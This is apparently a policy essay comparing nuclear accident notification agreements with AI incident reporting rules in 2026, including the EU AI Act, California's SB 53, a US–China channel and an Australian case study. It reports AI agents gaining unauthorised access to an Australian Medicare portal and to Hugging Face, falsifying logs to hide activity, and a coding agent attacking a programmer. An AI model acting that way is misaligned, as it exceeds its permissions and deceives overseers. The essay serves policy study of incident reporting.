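ECURIE's deeper duties might come from its small membership or from institutions that Euratom already had. Perhaps its members would also have told each other everything even without the agreement. In that case, ECURIE has detailed rules but little depth, as Downs and colleagues define it.

All twelve Community governments had signed the convention, and in the Decision of December 1987 they accepted more demanding duties towards each other. The group's smaller size could explain the extra duties, but so could its having its own institutions, or the fact that ministers had had more than a year to learn from the confusion over food after Chernobyl. Comparing the two agreements cannot by itself show which explanation is right.

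#### Small membership

Euratom members took on more duties in nuclear emergencies as membership grew, which suggests that ECURIE's depth did not depend on small numbers. Euratom had twelve members in 1987 and 28 when the Council adopted the basic safety directive of December 2013. That directive added a duty to coordinate protective measures, and it applies earlier in some emergencies than the 1987 Decision does. Gilligan observes that cooperation in the EU in general has also deepened as membership has grown.

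Small groups do not always have deep duties either. Both agreements had only two parties, but Finland's with the Soviet Union added much less to the convention than Austria's with Hungary. The number of members therefore seems a poor explanation for the depth of duties, at least for groups of up to 28.

The kind of states in the Community could still matter. They joined because they wanted a common market, and they accepted many other rules along with it. The Community did not select them for their openness about nuclear accidents, so ECURIE is less affected by selection than a treaty that only the most open governments chose to sign. But governments willing to share a market and a court may also be unusually willing to share bad news.

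#### Euratom's institutions

The evidence that institutions shaped the written duties is much stronger. Before anyone proposed the 1987 Decision, Euratom had a Council that could bind all twelve members without ratification, a Commission that could forward messages, and a court that every member accepted.

The United Kingdom is the clearest example of how these duties depend on membership. When it left Euratom, it lost its duties under the 1987 Decision. It still had the same reactors, the same neighbours and much the same officials, and nothing suggests that the British government had become less willing to share information about accidents.

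Euratom ties nuclear rules to other matters, and this resembles the penalties in Nordhaus's club. A government that disliked the notification duty could not drop it without leaving Euratom, which in practice would also have put the country's place in the common market in doubt. This link makes the duty hard to escape, but it also means that a country can end up leaving over an unrelated dispute, as the United Kingdom left ECURIE because of a much wider dispute over EU membership.

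Countries can also take on deep duties without institutions like these. The Nordic authorities share more than ECURIE requires, with no court to enforce it. Switzerland and Norway take part in ECURIE even though the Commission cannot bring a case against them. If they send messages as reliably as EU members do, the Court probably adds little in practice, but there seems to be no public record comparing them.

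#### What members would have done anyway

Some evidence suggests that members would have shared a good deal of information without ECURIE. They sent voluntary information messages about small events, Slovenia reported the Krško leak though no rule required it, and many countries shared air measurements after Fukushima. British agencies still contribute radiation readings even though they are outside ECURIE.

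These examples mostly concern harmless events or radiation from another country's accident. A government that reports a small leak at once may still hesitate to report an accident that could ruin its nuclear industry. Voluntary reports are therefore weak evidence about whether governments will report their own serious accidents, when they are most tempted to stay silent.

Other evidence points the opposite way. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, the data its members exchanged after Chernobyl were too poor to assess the hazards properly. None of them had caused the accident, so they had little to hide, but goodwill alone had not given them complete or comparable information. Belgium sent its alert about the Fleurus release only after a decision to restrict food had triggered its duty to notify. This is consistent with the duty making a difference, although Belgium was also waiting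 for test results.

ECURIE probably deepened reporting on measurements and food restrictions somewhat by making reports more regular and easier to compare. For serious accidents, there is not enough evidence to separate the effect of the rules from the openness of the governments that accepted them. No member has had a reactor accident that required an evacuation since the 1987 Decision took effect.

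Records of smaller events could narrow the uncertainty. Ten countries joined Euratom in 2004, several of them with nuclear power plants, and the United Kingdom left in 2020. Researchers could compare how quickly each country told its neighbours about similar events before and after its membership changed. They would need to know when each plant's operators recognised a problem and when each message went out, but governments have published both times for very few events.

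## How AI incidents are reported across borders in 2026

When a nuclear accident happens, a government has the duty to report it. Most rules on AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, instead require a company to report to a public authority. Few of these rules specify what that authority must tell other governments.

| Rule or channel | What sets off a report | Who reports to whom | How fast | Must another government hear? |
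|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident linked to a high-risk AI system | The provider, to the authority where the incident occurred | 2, 10 or 15 days at most | Yes, inside the EU, through the Commission |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | The developer, to the Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Article 55 does not require it |
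| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The developer, to a state office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| US–China channel | Not published | Each government, to the other | Not published | That is its purpose, but no published text creates a duty |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act of 2024 has one reporting duty for AI systems in high-risk uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the term "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

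- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

All four are things that have already happened. If an AI system at a waterworks ordered a dangerous dose of chlorine and an engineer cancelled the order in time, the event would not qualify, even if the water could have poisoned many people. The word "indirectly" widens the definition, which should therefore cover a case where software misreads a scan and a doctor who relies on it gives the wrong treatment.

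Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, such as those that help to run electricity networks or screen job applicants. The provider must report to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules, in the member state where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Even two days is slow by nuclear standards, since a wind of 18 kilometres an hour would carry a radioactive release more than 850 kilometres in that time.

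A European system that injured somebody in Brazil would not trigger the reporting duty, because the report goes to the country where the harm occurred. The duty also does not yet apply in practice, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that a failure could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. Like the nuclear treaties, the article sets no deadline in hours or days.

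The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the Code is voluntary, but that a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

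The Code's five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. A company that expects lawsuits may care more about this assurance than about the exact deadline. Governments face a similar worry under the Early Notification Convention, because a government that warns its neighbours concedes that an accident may harm them.

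### California, New York and China

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
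- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

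If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm. It therefore mostly helps when an incident has injured some people and threatens more, or when a model has deceived its developer.

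New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit for reporting safety incidents to the state. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on the subject.

China treats AI incidents as part of its national emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidance for companies that offer generative AI. The guidance deals with events inside China and sets out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's current measures mostly concern harmful content and security failures rather than catastrophes.

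### When one government must tell another

Inside the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires a national authority that receives a company's incident report to notify the Commission immediately, whether or not the authority has acted on the incident. The authority uses the EU's procedure for dangerous products, in which the Commission passes notices on to the other member states.

The route resembles ECURIE's, with the Commission as relay, but it starts much later. Suppose a provider learned on 1 March that its system had seriously injured a patient in Belgium, and reported it on 16 March, the last permitted day. Even if the Belgian authority and the Commission each passed the report on within an hour, Luxembourg would learn of the injury more than two weeks after the provider did.

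Article 79 creates a more direct duty. If an authority finds that a risky AI system breaks the Act and that the problem extends beyond its territory, it must inform the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. As with the 1987 Decision, the duty follows an official decision, so others can check when it arose. But the authority must first finish its evaluation, which may take weeks.

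The requirements for passing on incident reports are weakest for the most capable models. Their developers report to the AI Office, but Article 55 does not require the AI Office to forward the report to anyone. It may well do so, and a national authority may have received a copy from the company. Still, failures of these models are the most likely to affect several countries at once, and for nuclear incidents the 1987 Decision requires the Commission to forward what it receives.

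An older EU law, the 2022 cybersecurity directive known as NIS2, would cover some of the same events. It requires organisations such as hospitals, water suppliers and power companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant cyber incident. If the incident concerns two or more member states, the national authorities must generally inform the others affected without undue delay. An AI agent that broke into hospitals in Germany and Austria would trigger this duty, just as a human hacker would. However, the victims send the reports, and they may not know that an AI system was responsible or which company made it.

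None of these European provisions obliges a member state to warn a government outside the EU. If an incident in Bavaria threatened Swiss hospitals, officials could call the Swiss government, but the AI Act would not require them to. Under SB 53, California may send reports to the US federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, but it is not required to, and the law does not provide for sending reports abroad.

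Governments do have worldwide duties to report some events because of their effects, whatever the cause. The International Health Regulations require a state to notify the World Health Organization of a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, which would include an epidemic started with an AI system's help. The Early Notification Convention would cover a reactor accident caused by faulty AI software as it would any other. These warnings would concern the disease or the radiation. There appears to be no treaty that obliges a government to report an AI incident as such, before it has become another kind of emergency.

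### Dangers that come before harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested which real incidents would lead to an international response under criteria of their own design. They drew the criteria from AI laws and from rules on health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety. An assessor takes each incident through eight questions:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
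2. Is it of a type that the law excludes, such as military use?
3. Does it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, stolen weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes to the international level at once.
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should count together?
5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm at one of the two highest levels of severity?
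6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault elsewhere?

The answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

| Outcome | Incidents |
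|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | A cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code; mass production of sexualised fake images with xAI's Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; the planting of Russian propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
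| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets; a school shooting by a user whose violent conversations OpenAI had flagged internally |

The count depends partly on judgement. Neither the fake images nor the psychological harm reached the fourth level of the severity scale in any single category. Both were escalated because the assessors grouped many small harms and rated the total as severe. Someone who applied the scale strictly might have escalated three incidents instead of five. The researchers also chose the ten cases and graded their own framework, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently.

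Anyone can check their finding about triggers against the laws, so it does not depend on that count. Most triggers in the AI Act and SB 53 require confirmed harm, so they do not cover dangers that a company notices before harm occurs. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has given a user working instructions for a biological weapon. The developer has the conversation but cannot see what the user does next. Nobody has fallen ill, so the developer has no serious incident to report. If an attack follows months later, the doctors and police who respond will not have seen the conversation.

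Gomez and colleagues would require a report before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. Their model is the World Health Organization's rule on smallpox, under which a state must report even a single case. The nuclear convention also requires notification before harm occurs if a release is likely.

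They found only one trigger in either law that clearly applies before harm occurs, SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers. The Code of Practice's five-day rule on stolen weights partly fills this gap. The drawback of such early triggers is that someone at the company must decide which conversations are dangerous enough to report, and many of those reports will lead to no further action. Limiting the trigger to a short list of extreme cases, like the one in the third question, should keep the number of reports manageable.

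The framework discarded the ricin case because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Having to confirm the cause before warning anyone could also delay an authority by weeks, whereas a state with a damaged reactor must notify others whether or not it knows what went wrong.

The laws are also poorly suited to detecting harm that accumulates. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. One image would rank fairly low on a severity scale, and SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms address this by requiring them to count computer failures with the same cause together. For continuous harms, the researchers suggest requiring a report when the rate rises abnormally. That would work for a regulator with regular data from several companies, but less well for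 urgent warnings between governments, because it would be unclear exactly when the duty to report began.

### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models, and these could handle incident reports much as nuclear regulators do. An international network of these institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China.

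The network's founding statement commits the members to work together on research, testing, common guidance and the inclusion of more countries, but does not oblige them to notify each other of incidents or maintain a 24-hour contact point. The members have run joint tests of models, and in December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which suggests they still see measurement as its main task.

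Joint testing could still help in an emergency. Experts who have tested the same models together will understand a short message more quickly, as Danish experts would have understood one about Barsebäck. They will also know whom to call. But an institute can pass on only what it knows, and a developer's report may go to a different office, as in California, where it goes to the agency that also deals with wildfires and earthquakes.

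### The channel between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, are setting up a direct line. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

In September, US and Chinese officials discussed AI under their countries' trade consultation mechanism for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House released a fact sheet on the results.

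The fact sheet has one sentence on the channel, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026): the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The governments also set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

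Three days later, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether this dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide. The spokesman welcomed the talks but said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a few more details in New York on 10 November. He said he expects the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report based on the official text, says he described the channel as still being built. It would let each side quickly notify the other of serious incidents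 with its own models.

If that wording holds, the country a model comes from is responsible for the warning, wherever the harm occurs. The United States would warn China about an American agent that had got into Chinese computers, and China would do the same for a Chinese one. This resembles the convention, which places the duty on the state responsible for the reactor. It would work less well for models that anyone can download, because a government may not know what people in other countries are doing with a copy, and the developer has no logs of that use. Bessent also spoke of what the channel would allow, which is weaker than a duty to warn.

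Specialists interviewed by the US broadcaster VOA disagreed about a likely trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would bring earlier warning and many more messages. Chan's would be easier for rivals to accept, but it has the weakness Gomez and colleagues found in the AI Act.

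Triolo also said that each government would first need its own system for making companies report. Neither government has a complete one. In the United States, a report under SB 53 might reach a state office after 15 days, and that office could then decide whether to inform the federal government. The channel to Beijing might carry a message in seconds, but the federal government would first have to learn of the incident.

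Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

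By early December, neither government appeared to have published a trigger for sending a warning, a deadline, a list of what a message should contain or the names of the offices that would send and receive it. Governments can exchange telephone numbers privately, so the lack of published names is weak evidence that none were shared. The lack of a published trigger matters more, because nobody outside the two governments can tell when a warning is due. Unless the governments had agreed on a threshold in secret, their own officials would also have to decide case by case.

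Tensions had also risen. The United States further limited China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and at the end of November it warned American companies about growing risks in China. WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* says Trump and Xi still expected to meet at the G20 summit near Miami, which TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December.

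## Regional, universal and two-state notification for AI

The planned line between Washington and Beijing would connect only two governments. Other governments could form a club whose members accept demanding duties towards one another, or negotiate a universal convention with less demanding duties. There is a good argument for each model, and an AI incident in Australia in 2026 can be used to test all three.

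### A club of willing states

Few people seem to advocate an AI notification club by name, so the argument for one draws mainly on the record of nuclear notification agreements and on what allied governments already do together.

A handful of countries are home to nearly all the developers of the most capable models, so a small group could cover most of the likely sources of a serious incident. But China has many of those developers and would probably not join a group led by the United States. A group without China would still cover the American companies, including OpenAI, whose agents caused two of the best-known incidents of 2026. However, it would miss one of the two main sources.

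Supporters can also say that allies trust each other enough to share bad news. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning about AI-driven threats. According to Cyber Daily, they advised organisations to install security updates faster and to deal with old, unsupported systems. A government would find it much harder to report that one of its own companies had broken into an ally's computers than to give general advice like this, which embarrasses nobody.

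Unlike Euratom, the Five Eyes also have no council or court that can bind them. The Nordic authorities manage without a court, but they have worked together for decades, while most national AI institutes are only a few years old.

The main benefit of deep duties is earlier warning, because members would report near misses and strange behaviour before anyone was hurt. But AI agents make far more mistakes than reactors do, so notices about trivial errors could bury the important ones. A club could send reports of near misses only to the institutes that test models, and keep urgent messages for events that another government needs to act on. Euratom's nuclear safety directive treats minor incidents roughly this way.

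Finally, a club need not harm the states outside it, as long as its members promise to warn them too, and those states could join later. The promise matters because an AI agent can damage a hospital in a non-member state as easily as one in a member state. Parties to the Early Notification Convention already promise to warn states outside it.

Some proposals would treat outsiders much more harshly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would deny non-members access to technology that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised its use. That penalty would not suit a warning system, though it may suit a treaty meant to control a dangerous technology.

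### A universal convention

The proposal that refers most directly to the nuclear treaty is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). It cites the Early Notification Convention as a precedent for reporting the risks of frontier models across borders, and calls for a system centred on the United Nations. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from companies including Alibaba Cloud and Tencent.

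They argue that every country should have a place in the system because none can escape the effects of AI. They cite a United Nations count of seven recent initiatives on AI governance. Only seven of the 193 member states took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Those 118 states could still be harmed by AI, even if most have no leading developers and so would have little to report. Similarly, about a hundred of the 132 states in the nuclear convention have no nuclear power plant and joined mainly to receive warnings.

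Supporters also expect governments to accept a minimal duty because it requires little of them until something goes wrong. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites two reasons for doubt from earlier writers. AI develops faster than institutions can respond, and governments do not agree about its risks as they did about those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. The World Internet Conference accepts the point about speed, noting that treaty negotiations usually take years while AI changes from month to month.

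The nuclear convention took only five months, but governments negotiated it just after Chernobyl, and AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale. Still, a duty to warn requires less agreement than a duty to stop building something. Governments that disagree about superintelligence could agree that they should warn another country if an AI agent is out of control in its hospital computers.

Defining a reportable incident would be harder. The World Internet Conference suggests a shared classification of AI risks and points to the international scale for nuclear events, on which the Krško leak rated 0. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. A shared classification and common criteria would help officials report incidents in the same format, much as the common data format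 does for ECURIE and the IAEA, but they would not determine when a government has to report.

A universal convention would also need an organization to relay notifications. The IAEA was almost thirty years old when governments gave it that job in 1986, and AI has no equivalent body. The World Internet Conference proposes a new platform built around the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with a mandate from the General Assembly.

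*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which is mainly about India, makes a simpler proposal. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, already helps countries set up computer incident response teams, and its members could extend that work to AI incidents. Using existing teams would be quicker than creating a new body. The teams know how to handle computer break-ins, but they would know less about how to respond when a model had helped someone design a weapon.

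Several of these proposals go far beyond notification. The World Internet Conference also wants emergency procedures for suspending hazardous research and halting dangerous deployments. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty" that includes incident reporting and would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. A government might readily promise to send warnings but refuse everything else, so combining these measures in one treaty could lead it to reject the notification duty too.

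A framework convention would reduce that risk. States would first agree on general aims and basic duties, and those that wanted stricter rules could add them later in separate protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for such a convention on AI, and *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues) proposes one.

### A channel between the United States and China

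*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published as the September summit ended, argues for regular contact between Washington and Beijing. All three authors write for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The strongest reason for such contact is that either government could mistake the other's accident for an attack.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that if an incident involved the systems that control nuclear weapons, the message should quickly reach both leaders. Promptly admitting that an agent was acting without orders might then prevent retaliation.

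The other side might not believe that an incident was an accident, because a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. A history of smaller messages that turned out to be true would make the claim more credible, which is a good reason to use the channel for minor incidents as well as crises.

The argument also assumes that rivals can maintain a narrow channel when they agree on little else. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results in September might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to say little. He still thought talks could build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested starting by discussing how each country sees the risks. Finland's agreement with the Soviet Union,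 which began in a period of similar distrust, has survived, at least on paper.

The argument that two governments are enough because the leading developers are in their countries is less convincing. Incidents are likely to start in those countries but could do harm elsewhere, and the other 190 or so governments would not be notified. Defenders can reply that the channel was never meant to serve those governments. The argument therefore supports having a US–China channel, but not relying on it alone.

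### From the company to its government

All three models work only if a government first learns of the incident. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a rule for the United States based on its existing rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose a serious threat. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, even if it did no harm. The developer would have to report it to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it.

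This definition is clever because it adapts to each system. If a developer claimed that its model could not help an amateur find and exploit security flaws, a single conversation in which the model did so would be reportable. But the definition also gives developers a reason to make vague claims, since fewer incidents would contradict them. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a document that claims too little.

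Companies may worry that their reports will end up in court. A representative of The Future Society, a policy organisation, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that good reporting lowers the risk. A company that reports incidents and learns from them has evidence that it acted reasonably. That is probably true for a careful company, but a company whose report describes something careless will still worry.

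### The Australian portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

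The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed information including aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI found it in a review of past agent activity that began after nearly 700 of its agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise in July. Its security team had documented the Australian case by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The warning came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI had documented the breach after 54 days, then took another 29 to notify the agency.

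If US law had required OpenAI to tell its own government within 24 hours, the US government would have known by 13 August. The table shows what each kind of nuclear trigger, adapted to AI, would have required next if a notification agreement had bound both countries.

| Trigger modelled on | Who warns whom | Earliest date | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | United States warns Australia | 13 August | Whether the breach was significant enough |
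| 1987 Decision (ECURIE) | Probably nobody | None | Neither government took widespread measures to protect its public |
| Nordic agreements | United States warns Australia | July for a general warning, 13 August for the portal | Whether a company's internal review counts as raised preparedness |
| No agreement (what happened) | OpenAI warns Services Australia | 10 September | |

The convention's trigger easily covers the border crossing. A system under American control had accessed one in another country, so the United States would have been the state responsible. The weak point is the requirement of "significance". American officials could have read OpenAI's findings, seen no patient records in them and decided that the event was too small to report. Australian officials would surely have disagreed, because unauthorised access to a government system matters to them whatever is read. As with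 a radioactive release, the state where the event originated would have decided whether it mattered to the state affected.

ECURIE's trigger would have failed because it depends on a government deciding to protect its public, and for most of the period no government knew there was anything to decide. Even in September, Australian staff only repaired and secured their own systems. The trigger would work much better for an incident that led a government to shut down hospital networks or tell people to stop using a banking app, because such a decision would be as visible as an evacuation.

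The Hugging Face breach became public in July and led OpenAI to search for similar behaviour elsewhere. If that search counts as raised preparedness, the Nordic trigger would have required the United States to tell its partners in July that OpenAI's agents had been breaking into websites. Australia could then have checked its own records weeks before OpenAI found the right entry. Australian officials would have known what to look for, even though the message would not have mentioned Medicare.

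Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the case would probably also have gone to the international level. Loss of control is an automatic trigger, though someone would have to decide whether an agent that took unintended actions was out of control. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a plain-language account of the framework, says escalation must come early enough for countries to contain the problem together; in this case, little was left to contain after 83 days.

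Ortega's rule, however, would not have applied as written, because it covers systems that a developer has released to the public, and this agent was internal. He notes that developers could in principle write the same documents for internal use, and the Australian case is a strong argument for requiring them to.

Which countries belonged to the agreement would have mattered as much as what triggered a notification. A US–China channel would not have helped Australia. A Five Eyes agreement would have included both Australia and the United States, but if the portal had belonged to Indonesia, only a universal convention would have required a warning. Australia learned of the breach from a company's email even though it was already one of the closest American allies.

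#### What happened to the warning

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and had confirmed the weakness by 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

*OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay. He had good reason, but his own government also lost more than a week. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but OpenAI's email went to a different address. Every important nuclear agreement names a contact point so that notifications go to the right place. This is the easiest part of the nuclear system to copy, and governments could do it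 without agreeing on what should trigger a notification.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies will have to report immediately when their models misbehave, but the published text, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), says only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the text creates no duty and sets no start date.

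A law is due to go to Australia's parliament in 2027. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that reporting such cases is currently voluntary and that they would welcome a requirement.

Under such a law, a foreign company would notify the government of the affected country directly, a route that none of the three models includes. Skipping the company's own government would save time. But if a hundred countries passed similar laws, a developer whose agents had visited sites in all of them would face a hundred forms and deadlines. Companies would then have their own reasons to want a shared contact system.

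### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

After a reactor accident, weather forecasts can show which neighbouring countries are in danger. An AI agent can reach any computer connected to the internet, and copies of the same model may be running in dozens of countries. Bilateral agreements between bordering states therefore lose most of their value for AI, and a government may not know which countries are at risk even when it wants to warn them.

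The nuclear convention offers a partial remedy because it also covers nuclear-powered spacecraft, which can come down almost anywhere, and lets a state send its warning through the IAEA. For AI, this favours a central hub over many separate agreements. The sender could still call a government directly if records showed that an AI agent had been in its systems.

Companies also usually know about AI incidents before governments do. The operator of a nuclear plant knows first too, but it has a licence, a regulator and a duty to report, and international agreements assume all three. If AI agreements made the same assumption, warnings could arrive late, because a government required to warn others "forthwith" might not hear about the incident itself for a month.

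Euratom's safety directive involves plant operators as well as regulators in informing nearby countries. An AI agreement could likewise require each government to make its developers warn affected foreign authorities directly. OpenAI warned Australia without being obliged to, but it did so late and sent the warning to the wrong address.

AI has no equivalent of the instruments in Sweden that exposed the Chernobyl accident. The owner of a website may notice an intrusion but often cannot tell an AI agent from a human hacker or identify the company the agent came from. OpenAI had to search billions of its own evaluation and training runs to find the behaviour it was looking for, which no outsider could have done. This weakens the main deterrent to staying silent about an accident, which is the fear that somebody else will announce it first.

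Nuclear agreements offer only a limited remedy. Czechoslovakia agreed to measure radioactivity around its own plants and send Austria the results. Similarly, developers could keep records of their agents' outside connections and let independent experts inspect them. Governments could also require agents to identify their developer to every site they use. That would help with ordinary mistakes, but less with an agent evading controls. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

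Secrecy is a greater obstacle for AI than for civil nuclear power, and it mainly limits what a message can contain. A full account of an incident could reveal how a company trains its models, how capable an unreleased model is, or how to break into an unpatched system. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that how long a US–China channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

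An AI agreement could copy the 1987 Decision, whose national security exception applies only to the details that follow the first message. The agreement could require a short first message with the time, the systems affected and the developer's name. Technical details would go only to the people who have to fix the problem.

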